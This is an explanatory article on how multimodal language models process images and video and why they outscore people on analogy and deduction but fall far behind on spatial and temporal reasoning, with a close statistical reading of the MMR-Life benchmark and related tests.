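# Why multimodal language models do better at analogy and deduction than at reasoning about space and time

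## What do the four kinds of reasoning mean, and how does a model answer questions about images?

A multimodal large language model, also called a multimodal model or vision-language model, is a language model that takes images or video frames as input as well as text. Someone can give it a photograph of a bus timetable, ask when the next bus leaves, and get a written answer. The current Claude, GPT and Gemini models can all do this, as can models with downloadable weights such as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL.

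On some tests that use pictures, multimodal language models match or beat people at analogy and deduction. They fall far below people on questions about where things are, how a scene looks from another side, or which event came first. This is odd because people handle rooms and sequences of events with little effort, and because the same network answers all of these questions. The proposed explanations concern the training data, the way the network uses visual information, and the kinds of answer that training rewards.

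### The four kinds of reasoning

The definitions of the four kinds of reasoning here stay close to those in *MMR-Life* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test built from everyday photographs.

Analogical reasoning means applying a relation or similarity found in a known case to a new one. Suppose you are shown four pairs of trainers that a friend owns and asked which of five new pairs she would like. You would identify what her four pairs share, perhaps thick soles, and look for it among the new ones.

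Deductive reasoning means drawing a conclusion that must follow from given rules or premises. For example, a photograph shows six slices of bread and two slices of cheese, and a sandwich takes two slices of bread and one of cheese. How many sandwiches can you make? There is enough bread for three but only enough cheese for two, so the answer must be two.

Spatial reasoning means working out positions, directions, viewpoints, shapes or routes. One example is using a photograph of a living room, taken from the doorway, to work out whether the window would be on your left or your right if you sat on the sofa facing the television.

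Temporal reasoning means working out the order, duration or timing of events. An example is deciding which of four shuffled photographs of a birthday party was taken first. The candles and the state of the cake are probably enough to tell.

Spatial reasoning is the broadest of the four kinds. *Multimodal Spatial Reasoning in the Large Model Era* (Zheng, Dongfang and colleagues, 2025) defines it by its inputs and outputs. The inputs are pictures, video, 3D scans, sound or text, together with a stated frame of reference. The output is a written answer, a geometric quantity such as a box or a path, or an action for a robot. The paper lists types ranging from locating objects and judging distances to planning routes and applying rotations.

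Liu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, instead sort the tasks in three ways. The first is by frame of reference. "The front of the car" depends on the car itself, while "beside the tree" depends on something else in the scene. The second is by precision, since "near the door" is a looser claim than "1.2 metres from the door". The third is by whether the task requires changing the scene mentally, by turning an object or moving the viewer, as the living-room question does. Liu and colleagues also separate perception (identifying the sofa and the window), understanding (fitting them into one layout) and reasoning proper (rotating the layout to the sofa's point of view). A wrong answer can come from any of these.

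The four kinds of reasoning overlap. Suppose the first picture shows a mug with its handle pointing right, the second shows the same mug after a quarter turn, and the third shows a teapot. The question asks which option completes the pair. This is an analogy in form, but solving it requires working out a rotation, which is spatial reasoning. Deductive tasks can also depend on perception. One of Li and colleagues' deductive tasks shows the cards in a game of Texas Hold 'em and asks who wins. The rules determine the winner, but a model that misreads one card can reason correctly and still name the wrong player. Another of their deductive tasks gives the name of a dish and shuffled photographs of its preparation, and asks for the cooking order, which by their own definition is at least partly temporal reasoning.

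Li and colleagues told their question writers to keep the types of reasoning separate, but a label still reflects which skill the designers thought a question mainly needs. A model's "deduction" score is its score on the particular tasks labeled deduction, so it is worth checking which tasks those were.

### From photograph to answer

Take a photograph of a desk and the question "Is the mug to the left or to the right of the laptop?"

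The software first resizes the image and cuts it into small squares called patches. The experiments in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) use images of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 14 by 14, which makes 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 in all. The mug might cover a dozen of them.

The model's vision encoder turns the patches into numerical vectors, one for each patch. Most encoders are transformers, networks built on a mechanism called attention. For each item, attention computes a weighted mixture of information from the other items. After many layers of this (27 in the encoder that Brown and colleagues use), the vector for a patch on the mug's handle also carries information about the patches around it.

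These vectors are not yet in a form that the language model can take in, so a small network called the projector converts them. In the design in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), the projector treats each patch vector separately, and the language model then processes the results exactly as if they were word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. In symbols, with *x* for the image and *q* for the question:

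- V = E(x), where the encoder E gives *n* vectors of the encoder's own length
- Z = P(V), where the projector P gives *n* vectors of the length the language model uses
- input to the language model = [Z ; emb(q)], the converted patches followed by the embedded words of the question

The vectors in Z are the visual tokens. A projector that handles one patch at a time cannot compare the mug with the laptop, so any comparison has to happen in the encoder before it or the language model after it. Some projectors also reduce the number of vectors. The one described in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) merges each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into one visual token, which would reduce 256 vectors to 64.

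The language model now has one long sequence, with the picture first and the words after it. It is a transformer too, and its attention lets each word of the question draw on every token before it, including the patches that show the mug. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the usual formula for one unit of attention:

Attn(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M) V

The network computes the matrices Q, K and V from the tokens (this V is not the encoder's output above), and *d* is the length of the vectors being compared. The product QKᵀ scores how relevant each token is to every other token, softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the mask M blocks attention to later tokens.

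Flattening a picture into a sequence creates a problem for questions about space. In a grid 16 patches wide, the patch directly below another comes 16 places later in the sequence, and nothing in the sequence marks the two as neighbours. Models therefore attach position codes to the tokens. Qwen3-VL's codes have separate parts for height, width and time. To judge whether one object is left of another, a model relies on these codes and on the layout information that the encoder has put into the vectors.

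At the end of the sequence, the language model computes a score for every token that could come next. If the options are "A: left" and "B: right", a tester can compare the scores of the two letters. More often, the model writes out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then gives the letter.

Most developers start from an encoder already trained on another task, often matching images with texts. Kimi K3, a 2026 Chinese model, has an encoder trained from scratch along with the rest of the model. Some recent models have no encoder and feed the patches almost unprocessed into the language model. Brown and colleagues compared these approaches using the same data and total computing budget. The from-scratch encoder did as well as a pretrained one. The encoder-free models did worse on questions about images, even when the researchers enlarged the language part by as many parameters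 as the encoder would have had.

Resizing also matters, because detail lost at the first step never reaches the later ones. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6000 by 6000 pixel image on GPT-5.6. At its original size, the image would need 35,344 patches, which is over the limit. After resizing, it needs 2,500, and each patch covers a square of the original about 120 pixels wide.

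### How video enters

A video reaches the model as a series of still frames. According to Google's *Video understanding* guide, Gemini models by default take one frame per second, use either 66 or 258 tokens per frame depending on the resolution setting, and add a timestamp every second. Ten minutes of video at the higher setting comes to 600 frames and about 155,000 tokens, not counting the sound. The model does not see a hand clap that falls between two frames, and Google warns that fast action may lose detail at this rate.

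Models often have to drop more frames from long videos. The model in *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), which turns text, images and video into vectors that a program can compare, starts with one frame per second. It then cuts these to a fixed limit by keeping either the first frames or an evenly spaced selection. With a limit of 60 frames, even spacing over a ten-minute video leaves one frame every ten seconds.

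The model gets information about time from frame order and labels. The method in *Video MLLMs Are Implicitly Early In-Fusion* (2026) puts a timestamp marker before each frame. Qwen3-VL similarly uses ordinary text such as "3.0 seconds". Its predecessor instead tied position codes to clock time, but the Qwen team dropped that scheme because it produced very large, sparse codes for long videos and needed costly training data at many frame rates.

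Newer Gemini models also have what Google calls an agentic mode, in which the model chooses which parts of the video to load and at what frame rate. Google recommends it for long videos and for questions about specific moments.

### How developers train such a model

Training usually starts from a language model already trained on a very large body of text. In the first visual stage, image-text pretraining, the model sees an image and learns to predict the words that go with it, such as a caption or the text on a scanned page. The Qwen team first trained only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens, with the encoder and the language model frozen. They then trained all the parts together on roughly two trillion more tokens, a mixture of image-text data, plain text and some video. Smaller projects follow the same order. In *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026), the projector's stage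 uses 558,000 image-text pairs. At this stage the error signal comes only from the words, so the model learns mostly what the text mentions about a picture.

The next stage is instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples). Each example pairs a request with a good response, such as a question about a chart with its answer, or a request to describe a photograph with a description. Qwen3-VL's set has about 1.2 million examples, a third of them text only. For the version that writes a chain of thought, the examples include worked reasoning. The team also removed any mathematics problem that a text-only model could solve without the picture, because such problems would not train the model to use images. Developers can choose examples to address a known weakness. For example, about 18% of the 16.81 billion fine-tuning tokens for the model in *LoopVL*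 (2026) came from a dataset of spatial questions.

Reinforcement learning usually comes last. The model produces several answers to the same question, a program or a second model grades them, and training makes the better-graded answers more likely. For the reasoning part of this stage, the Qwen team used about 30,000 questions in mathematics, coding, logic, visual puzzles and locating objects in images. They chose tasks whose answers a program could check by rule. They sampled 16 answers to each question, then dropped the image questions that the model never got right and any question that it got right more than 90% of the time. This stage uses far less data than the earlier ones. LoopVL's reinforcement learning used about 6 million tokens, roughly one for every 2,800 in its fine-tuning.

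### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. If a test has 250 questions and the model gets 150 right, its accuracy is 60%.

How good a model's accuracy is depends on the chance level, the score that random guessing would give. Chance is 20% with five options, as in the questions of Li and colleagues, and 50% with two. An accuracy of 55% is therefore respectable on a five-option test but only slightly better than guessing on a two-option one. Guessing also gives different scores on different attempts. On 250 five-option questions, a pure guesser gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 6, and scores between roughly 15% and 25% about 95% of the time. A model that scores 23% on such a test may be doing no better than guessing. Scores can even fall clearly below chance when the wrong options, called distractors, are tempting enough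 to draw answers away from the right one.

A model can also beat chance without using the picture if the wording of the question gives the answer away. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* checks for this with a blind control, in which the same model gets the same prompt with the images removed. The difference between the two scores is the net effect of the images. Few published scores come with such a control.

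The human baseline is the score of a group of people on the same test. The gap between people and a model is normally given in percentage points, the difference between the two percentages. If people score 90% and a model 60%, the gap is 30 percentage points, although the model's score is a third lower than theirs. The size of the gap depends on who took the test. Li and colleagues recruited 12 students, and another group could well have scored differently on the same questions.

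## How large is the gap when one test covers every kind of reasoning?

Scores from different tests are hard to compare because the tests differ in their chance level, their pictures and the people who took them. MMR-Life avoids much of this problem by testing the same models on seven kinds of reasoning in one format. It has 2,646 five-option questions on 19,108 images, about seven images per question. Li and colleagues ran 37 models on it, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest.

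Three of the seven kinds are new here. Abductive reasoning means finding the most plausible explanation for something that happened, such as why a man turned to his left after shaving (his shirt was there). Causal reasoning means working out the likely effect of a cause. Inductive reasoning means working out a pattern from examples, such as using several leaves with the same disease to pick out another leaf that has it.

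### How the test works

Li and colleagues required every question to use pictures of things from everyday life, or realistic simulations of them, and to be answerable without specialist knowledge. Most of the pictures are photographs or video frames. A few tasks fit the idea of everyday life only loosely, using scenes from Tom and Jerry cartoons or computer-generated images of colliding balls and cylinders.

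The team started with about 3,200 questions. A program wrote those whose answers came with the images, such as the order of video frames, and people wrote the rest. The team then tested three small models on every question and removed the questions that all three answered correctly. This lowers every model's score a little and those three models' scores the most, so little can be concluded from their overall results of 19% to 25%. Finally, the team removed questions that were ambiguous or had more than one right answer.

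Each kind of reasoning has three tasks. These are the ones behind the four scores that matter most here.

The 568 **analogy** questions come from three tasks. The first shows three animals and asks for a fourth that relates to the third as the second does to the first. If the animals are a shark, an oyster and a bear, the answer is a caterpillar, because it is a small invertebrate that the larger animal eats. The second task is the question about a friend's trainers, which sometimes includes pairs that the friend dislikes. The third shows paintings by one artist and asks which of five others is by the same artist. GPT-5 solved one of these by recognising Edgar Degas from the dancers and jockeys and then naming the painters of the other four options. Only the animal task has the form "A is to B as C is to D".

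The 282 deduction questions come from three tasks. One asks how many robots you can build from the spheres, cubes and cylinders in two pictures, which is the same kind of problem as the sandwich one. The other two are the poker and recipe tasks from the previous section. The poker question shows fifteen cards and lists the ranking of hands, so the model doesn't have to know the rules.

The 255 spatial reasoning questions cover three tasks. In one, the model is told that the washing machine is south of the microwave and has to work out which direction the carpet is from the kettle. In another, it looks at successive views of an object, such as a toy, and estimates how far and in which direction the camera turned. In the third, it plans a route. For example, a robot that can only go forward or make quarter and half turns has to get from the refrigerator to the recycling bin.

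In the 542 **temporal reasoning** questions, models put shuffled surveillance pictures of a crowd in order, choose the next frame in a sequence filmed mostly from a car, or find the part of a clip in which an action happens. The last task includes "not shown" as an option.

Li and colleagues give scores for each kind of reasoning but not for each task, so you cannot tell from a low spatial score whether a model is worse at routes or at camera angles.

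### The scores

The human scores below come from students who answered a sample of 210 questions, while the models answered every question on the test. All scores are percentages, and the last column is in percentage points.

| Kind of reasoning | People | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 minus people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical | 57.65 | 78.87 | 73.77 | +21.22 |
| Inductive | 63.41 | 78.32 | 73.66 | +14.91 |
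| Deductive | 70.59 | 80.14 | 79.43 | +9.55 |
| Abductive | 79.76 | 53.75 | 54.40 | −26.01 |
| Causal | 75.00 | 41.06 | 36.99 | −33.94 |
| Temporal | 79.76 | 41.70 | 35.79 | −38.06 |
| Spatial | 79.76 | 17.25 | 25.10 | −62.51 |

GPT-5 beat the students by 21 points on analogy and by almost 10 on deduction. It trailed them by 38 points on temporal reasoning and by more than 62 on spatial reasoning. The students scored lowest on analogy, and spatial reasoning was one of their three best categories.

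GPT-5 answered 226 of the 542 temporal questions correctly, where guessing would get about 108, so it has some ability here, though much less than people have. On the spatial questions it got 44 of 255, slightly fewer than the 51 or so expected from guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best spatial score of any model, with 64 correct, which is roughly what the luckiest of 37 guessers would get. But Gemini 2.5 Flash came second with 61, so the Gemini models may have a little real skill.

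On spatial reasoning, 34 of the 37 models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 9.41%. The scores were probably this low because the wrong answer choices were tempting, since the test's designers took them from mistakes that three of the tested models had made.

All 37 models are far below people on space and time, while only eleven beat the students on analogy, eight on induction and five on deduction. Almost all of the models that beat them are commercial ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Skywork-R1V-38B, an open model, got only 10.39% on analogy. The claim that multimodal models outdo humans at analogy is therefore true only of the strongest ones.

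Li and colleagues also report an overall gap of 14 points between GPT-5 (58.69%) and people (72.28%), but they average the two scores differently. GPT-5's figure is its score over all questions, so analogy counts for more than twice as much as spatial reasoning. The human figure is a plain average of the seven rows above. A plain average for GPT-5 is 55.87%, which makes the gap about 16 points. Weighting the human scores by the number of questions gives 70.91%, which makes the gap about 12. Either method is valid, but the overall gap is not very informative, since it changes by four points with the weighting and the gaps in the separate rows range from +21 to −63.

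### Causes and explanations are weak too

The table shows that the models' weaknesses extend beyond space and time. GPT-5 was about 26 points behind people on abductive reasoning and 34 behind on causal reasoning, close to its temporal deficit. No model matched the students on either. The best causal score, 44.11%, came from Claude Sonnet 4 with its thinking mode on.

Many of these questions may really test reasoning about space and time. Both kinds include a task about chains of collisions, and one of the causal tasks asks where a liquid would flow if you took away a stick. One abductive question asked what set a green cylinder moving. GPT-5 answered that it was a purple ball hitting a red cylinder, but the green cylinder was already moving by then, so the mistake was about the order of events. This explanation fits the cartoon questions less well. When a model gives the wrong reason for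 Tom the cat covering his eyes, it has usually misunderstood the story.

There is another way to draw the line, and I think it fits the scores better than "space and time against the rest".

Analogy questions and most inductive ones use pictures of separate examples, such as four paintings or three pairs of shoes. Abductive, causal and temporal questions mostly use frames from a single event, and spatial questions use several views of one room or object. Li and colleagues, explaining why they didn't use video, write that analogy and induction often need parallel images, whereas video mostly supplies images in sequence. On this reading, the models do well on questions that require comparing pictures and badly on those that require fitting them together.

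Exceptions include the recipe task, which uses a sequence of photographs and counts as deduction, and an inductive task that uses yearly maps of where a bird species lives. MMR-Life also can't separate the effect of the kind of reasoning from that of the arrangement of pictures, because each kind nearly always comes with its own arrangement. Separating them would take analogy questions about single scenes, or spatial questions that don't require combining views.

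### Which scores go together

Li and colleagues also asked whether models that do well on one kind of reasoning do well on another. They used the Pearson correlation, which for two kinds of reasoning *x* and *y* is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the scores of model *i*, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all models. The result is 1 if the two sets of scores rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

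The correlation was 0.97 between analogy and induction but only 0.40 between spatial and inductive reasoning. Li and colleagues then grouped the kinds of reasoning by repeatedly joining the most correlated ones. Analogy and induction formed a pair, and spatial reasoning ended up far from everything else. The team concludes that analogy and induction share a pattern of abstracting rules from features, and that models can hardly learn spatial skills from non-spatial tasks.

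The first conclusion is plausible, but the correlation of 0.97 might reflect the tasks' shared format as much as a shared kind of reasoning. "Which painting is by the same artist?" and "Which leaf has the same disease?" are nearly the same question with different pictures.

The second conclusion is harder to support because the spatial scores are so close together, mostly between 10% and 18%. On 255 questions, luck can easily move a score by two points, and this random variation pulls a correlation towards zero. A model with more spatial skill than another may not score higher on a test where almost every model is below chance.

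Temporal scores rise with a model's general strength, while spatial scores barely do. Across the published scores of the 37 models, temporal reasoning has a correlation of about 0.75 with inductive reasoning and about 0.60 with spatial reasoning. For the reason just given, this is only weak evidence that the two weaknesses have different causes.

### What the wrong answers look like

Li and colleagues randomly sampled 20 wrong answers from each kind of reasoning for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, or 140 per model, and looked for the cause of each. They attributed 32% of the mistakes to reasoning errors. Of these, 42% were confusions about time, 24% swapped cause and effect, and 24% skipped a key step. Abstraction errors and knowledge errors each made up 17% of all mistakes, and perception errors 12%. The rest included misread questions and invented details.

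An abstraction error means misidentifying what a set of examples has in common. GPT-5 saw boxing, judo, arm wrestling and sumo and chose steer wrestling as the next sport, but the answer key gives tug of war, because all four are contests between people. In a question about building robots, GPT-5 made a perception error by counting three cylinders in a picture that had four. The rest of its arithmetic was correct, and its answer was off by one.

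The sample gives each kind of reasoning the same weight, but GPT-5's mistakes were not spread evenly. Spatial and temporal questions account for about 527 of its roughly 1,093 wrong answers on the whole test (48%), but 29% of the sample. A sample that matched GPT-5's actual mistakes would probably contain a higher share of confusions about time.

The error labels are also debatable. The paper works through one failure from each of the three spatial tasks and calls all three knowledge errors, although none involves a missing fact. The explanation under a question about flowing liquid belongs to one about colliding balls, so the checking was not perfect.

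### A room with the compass reversed

In one of those spatial failures, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to say where a Minion toy was relative to a toy pony. It had photographs of a bedroom and one clue, that the chair was east of a Hello Kitty toy.

Gemini began well. The chair is to the left of Hello Kitty, so left must be east. By Gemini's description, the Minion sits on the bed near the back wall, and the pony is on the floor, closer to the camera and further right. The Minion is therefore east of the pony and further back. The only remaining step is to work out which direction "back" is. If you face the back wall and east is on your left, you are facing south, so the Minion is southeast of the pony, which was the correct option.

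Gemini assumed the back wall was north, as on a map, and answered northeast. But east cannot be on the left when north is ahead. Li and colleagues attribute the error to confusing left and right, but Gemini's left and right match the correct answer, so its mistake was in the compass directions.

GPT-5 made a comparable mistake when it had to say how the camera moved between three photographs of a toy shark. According to the answer key, the camera started behind the shark and slightly to its right. Seen from above, it moved 30 degrees clockwise, to directly behind the tail, and then 150 degrees counterclockwise, until it was almost in front of the head. GPT-5 answered 30 degrees clockwise and then another 45, which would leave the camera behind the shark on its left. Yet its explanation describes the third picture as closer to a view from the front right, which fits the correct answer better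 than the one it gave.

### A crowd in reverse

The example of a temporal failure uses five shuffled pictures of a shopping mall. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed a group that included a small child in red. It first noted that the group was walking away from the camera, then described the group as furthest away in picture 5, nearer in picture 3, nearer still in picture 1, and out of sight in pictures 4 and 2.

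If the group is walking away, the picture where it is farthest off must come last. The order then ends in 1-3-5, and the only option that fits is 2-4-1-3-5. Gemini answered 5-3-1-4-2, the exact reverse. It also traced a woman and a couple through the pictures and cited them as support for its answer.

You can tell from positions along a path which pictures are neighbours in time, but the same positions fit the sequence both forwards and backwards, so they could not really confirm the order. You need something else to fix the direction, such as which way people are facing. Gemini had that information in its first step but did not use it. It had worked out nearly everything about the order, but its answer was wrong in every position except the middle one.

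### Newer models

All 37 models date from 2024 and 2025, so GPT-5's 17% is a poor guide to how a model from late 2026 would score. Li and colleagues released the questions and code on 27 February 2026, so anyone can test a newer model, but nobody appears to have published a score for one.

Other tests give some idea of the gap, though their questions differ and their percentages are not comparable with those above. *Plan-Bench* (2026) tests reasoning and planning in the kind of physical surroundings a robot would face. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.5% on its "state recognition" questions and 82.9% on "mirror distinction", but only 31.3% on "spatial relations". Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.0% on spatial relations and 22.0% on "occlusion order". The temporal scores were just as uneven, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 93.3% on "progress tracking" and 30.0% on "persistent counting". A single spatial or temporal score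 for either model would hide most of this variation.

*VGenST-Bench* (2026) sorts its video questions into three levels. Questions on the lowest level are about what a single frame shows, and those on the highest require combining space and time. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, fell from 90.2% on the lowest level to 65.3% on the middle one and 36.4% on the highest. People went from 99.4% to 97.9%.

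## How far can the comparison with people be trusted?

Every human score on MMR-Life comes from twelve students. Li and colleagues picked ten questions from each of the 21 tasks, for a pool of 210 questions, 30 for each kind of reasoning. Each student answered 50 questions drawn from this pool, which gave 600 answers in total, or fewer than three per question on average.

The paper gives only percentages, but one set of counts reproduces all seven and adds up to 600. By these counts, 67 of the 84 answers to spatial questions were right (79.76%), compared with 49 of the 85 answers to analogy questions (57.65%).

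### The margin of error

The usual margin of error for a percentage is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of answers. In about 95% of samples, the true value lies within this distance of the measured one. For the spatial questions, p is 0.798 and n is 84, so the margin is about 9 points. The students' true level could be anywhere from 71% to 88%.

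The real margin is probably wider, because the formula treats the 84 answers as unrelated. Each student gave about seven of them, and a student with a poor sense of direction would get several wrong. If each student gives m answers, and any two of those answers have a correlation of ρ, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With seven answers each, the 9-point margin becomes 11 points if the correlation is 0.1 and 13 points if it is 0.2. Li and colleagues don't give scores for each student, so the true correlation is unknown.

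People's scores vary on the same test. *11PLUS-BENCH* (2025) consists of spatial puzzles from aptitude tests for children of about eleven, such as predicting where the holes will be in a folded and punched sheet of paper. Three people with science or engineering degrees each answered the same 402 puzzles and scored 72%, 85% and 87%, an average of 81%. At least two of them were right on 356 puzzles, so a majority vote would have scored 89%. MMR-Life's baseline is an average of individuals, so it describes a typical student, not what a small group could do together.

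The students also had to work without books or the internet. This probably lowered their scores most on questions where a model's memory helps, such as recognising a painter.

Each gap between GPT-5's score and people's is subject to error in both scores. On the full test, the margin of error for each gap is about 10 points, or more if answers cluster. GPT-5's deficits of 26 to 63 points are well outside that margin. Its 21-point lead on analogy is also large enough to trust, and its 15-point lead on induction is probably real. Its measured lead on deduction is almost 10 points, but the true lead could be zero.

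### The same 210 questions

Li and colleagues also scored 25 of the models on only the 210 questions the students saw. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, with the counts worked out as above.

| Kind of reasoning | Students' right answers | GPT-5 minus people, full test | GPT-5 minus people, same 210 | Gemini 2.5 Pro minus people, same 210 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical | 49 of 85 | +21 | +9 | +22 |
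| Inductive | 52 of 82 | +15 | +3 | −13 |
| Deductive | 60 of 85 | +10 | +3 | +6 |
| Abductive | 67 of 84 | −26 | −16 | −16 |
| Causal | 72 of 96 | −34 | −22 | −15 |
| Temporal | 67 of 84 | −38 | −30 | −43 |
| Spatial | 67 of 84 | −63 | −50 | −50 |

On the subset, GPT-5 leads and trails the students on the same kinds of reasoning as on the full test, but every gap is smaller. The subset has only 30 questions of each kind, which raises the margin of error on each gap to nearly 20 points, so none of GPT-5's three leads can be distinguished from a tie. Its temporal and spatial deficits remain clear. Gemini 2.5 Pro beats the students in induction on the full test but trails them on the subset.

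On the subset, GPT-5 averages 57.62% and the students average 72.28%, a gap of about 15 points. In the full test, the size of the overall gap depended on the weighting. The subset has 30 questions for each kind of reasoning, so averaging over questions and averaging over kinds of reasoning give the same result.

Some of the subset scores are hard to believe. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 23.92% on all the spatial questions but 50.00% on the 30 in the subset. A random draw of 30 questions would produce a jump that large about once in a thousand tries, though 25 models and seven kinds of reasoning gave 175 chances for an unusual result. Luck can't explain GPT-4.1's fall from 67.38% to 16.67% on deduction, where it got 5 questions right instead of the expected 20 or so. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 35.74% to zero on analogy, although guessing would get about 6 of 30 right. The subset run may have used different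 settings or contained a scoring fault. GPT-5's changes are small enough to be chance, but it would be unwise to trust the subset's exact figures over those from the full test.

### Where the wrong options came from

Every question has four wrong options, and Li and colleagues made them in different ways for different tasks. This could distort the comparison between kinds of reasoning.

For the spatial questions, the researchers had GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-32B answer without answer options, collected the wrong answers, and picked the best four by hand. Three of the prompts in their appendix match the three spatial tasks exactly. One requires a compass direction, one a camera rotation in degrees, and one a list of moves for a robot.

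When the options are pictures, a program sampled the wrong ones by rule. All the analogy and induction questions seem to have picture options, and they make up 997 of the 1,192 questions that do. The other 195 are presumably the temporal questions about the next frame of a drive. A few tasks have nearly fixed options. The poker question always offers the five players, and the question about when an action happens offers the beginning, middle or end, the whole sequence, or "not shown".

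This division closely matches the results. GPT-5 beat people where most wrong options came from a rule or a fixed list. It trailed them most on spatial questions, where every wrong option started as a model's mistake.

Options sampled by rule can be generic. Li and colleagues print two animal analogies, one about a shark and an oyster, the other about a wolf and mice. The wrong options in both are an antelope, a badger, a bat and a bear. Two examples can't show how common this is, but these animals were clearly not chosen to fit each relation.

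Wrong options made from mistakes can push a score below chance. Suppose a model can solve 10% of the questions on a test with five options each, where chance is 20%. It gets a wrong answer on the rest, and six times out of ten that answer is among the options, so the model picks it. The other four times it guesses and is right a fifth of the time. Its score is 10% + 90% × 0.4 × 0.2, or about 17%. If its wrong answers were never among the options, it would score 10% + 90% × 0.2, or 28%, with the same ability.

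GPT-5's spatial score was about 17%. To see how much tempting wrong options could have lowered it, assume that all 17% was skill and that those options made every guess wrong. With neutral options, it would have guessed a fifth of the remaining 83% correctly, for a total of about 34%. It might do a little better by ruling some options out. A score of 34% is still about 46 points below the students, so the tempting options can explain why scores fell below 20% but not most of the gap.

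The models' scores give this explanation some support. Of the 37 models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 20% on spatial reasoning. Google and Anthropic, which developed them, made none of the three models that supplied the mistakes. But Google's small open Gemma models scored only 10% to 13%.

Some of the options made from mistakes are easy to dismiss. In a question about a Bundt cake recipe, two proposed orders include a picture 9, which doesn't exist, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ruled them out for that reason. In a question about a toy rabbit, two wrong options both describe a 90-degree clockwise rotation. Since only one option can be right, a careful guesser can drop both and have a one-in-three chance of being correct.

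### Taking the options away

Open questions avoid the problem of tempting options because the model has to produce its own answer. In *SPATIALAB*, Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026) asked 1,400 spatial questions about realistic scenes, each both with four options and as an open question. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the open answers and agreed with the majority of human graders 88% of the time. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025.

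| | Four options | Open answer | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.57% | 64.93% | 22.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.29% | 40.93% | 13.36 |
| InternVL3.5-72B | 54.93% | 23.36% | 31.57 |
| o4-mini | 53.21% | 37.86% | 15.35 |

Without answer options, people and the average model both scored about 23 points lower, so the models stayed far behind people. This is good evidence that the spatial gap doesn't depend on the choice of wrong options. The ranking of the models changed a lot, though. InternVL3.5-72B was narrowly the best with options but trailed GPT-5-mini by more than 17 points without them.

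People's 65% score on open questions probably understates what they could see, since an answer can be marked wrong for being vaguer than the reference answer. Open questions also need a grader, which makes mistakes.

Wasi and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 40% of the questions and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy rose by 11 points with answer options but by only 1 point without them, which suggests that it mostly learned to pick from a list. The size of the gain is uncertain because the model's starting scores don't match those in the main results. They advise testing models both with and without options, checking the wrong options for flaws, and reporting scores for each type of task.

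### Taking the pictures away

A blind control, which removes the images from the prompt, would show how much of a score comes from the wording alone. Suppose a model scores 60% on five-option questions with the images and 35% without them. The images add 25 points, although the full score is 40 points above the 20% expected from guessing.

Li and colleagues report no run without the pictures, which would be useful for several of their tasks. In the questions about human behaviour, people wrote the right answers and models wrote the wrong ones. One question shows a man looking to his left after shaving. The right option mentions the shirt he is about to put on, while one of the wrong options has him responding "to something in his environment". Someone who had never seen the pictures might well choose the shirt because it is so specific. The team rewrote options whose length or format stood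 out, which reduces the problem, but they didn't measure how much of it remained.

In the task about when an action happens, the answer to both printed examples is "at the beginning". That may be a coincidence, but if 40% of the questions had that answer, a model that always chose it would score 40%.

Analogy questions need a different control because the options are pictures too. A tester could show the options and hide only the pictures in the question. A model could get some questions right by picking the odd one out. In the shark analogy, the right answer, a caterpillar, is the only invertebrate among the options, and in an induction question about motor sports, the right answer is the only motor sport. If models still scored well above 20% without the question's pictures, some of their lead over people would come from the way the options were sampled.

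The control would also help interpret the spatial scores. If GPT-5 still got 17% on the spatial questions with the pictures removed, the pictures were not improving its score.

Another solution is to give every question in a task the same wording, so that the wording can't hint at the answer. For *StateSight*, Lin (2026) used a program to draw 900 simple images for three such tasks. In one, the model sees an unfolded cube and has to say which face will end up opposite a highlighted one. In another, it counts the blocks in a tower, including hidden ones that hold others up. In the third, it counts the separate grey regions in a grid.

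### Which questions are hard, and for whom

Lin gave 60 of these questions to 30 adults, who had to reply with just an answer, as the models did. The models were GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, both from 2026.

| Task | People | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube nets | 80.8% | 59.3% | 53.3% |
| Cube towers | 68.8% | 33.3% | 18.7% |
| Grey regions | 64.3% | 28.3% | 7.3% |

People and models were not tested under equal conditions. People couldn't use calculators or make drawings, but they had unlimited time and could zoom in. Lin turned off both models' reasoning, limited their answers to 128 or 64 tokens, and sent GPT-5.5 its images at low detail. The gap is therefore between people who had time to think and models that had to answer immediately. As with MMR-Life, the models also answered more questions than the people, 300 per task against 20.

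Lin asked for a written derivation on 30 questions per task. GPT-5.5 did no better. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 7.3% to 30.0% on the grey regions, though Lin warns that the smaller set of questions may explain the gain. Still, it answered 9 of the 30 correctly, when its earlier accuracy would predict about 2, so the derivation may have helped.

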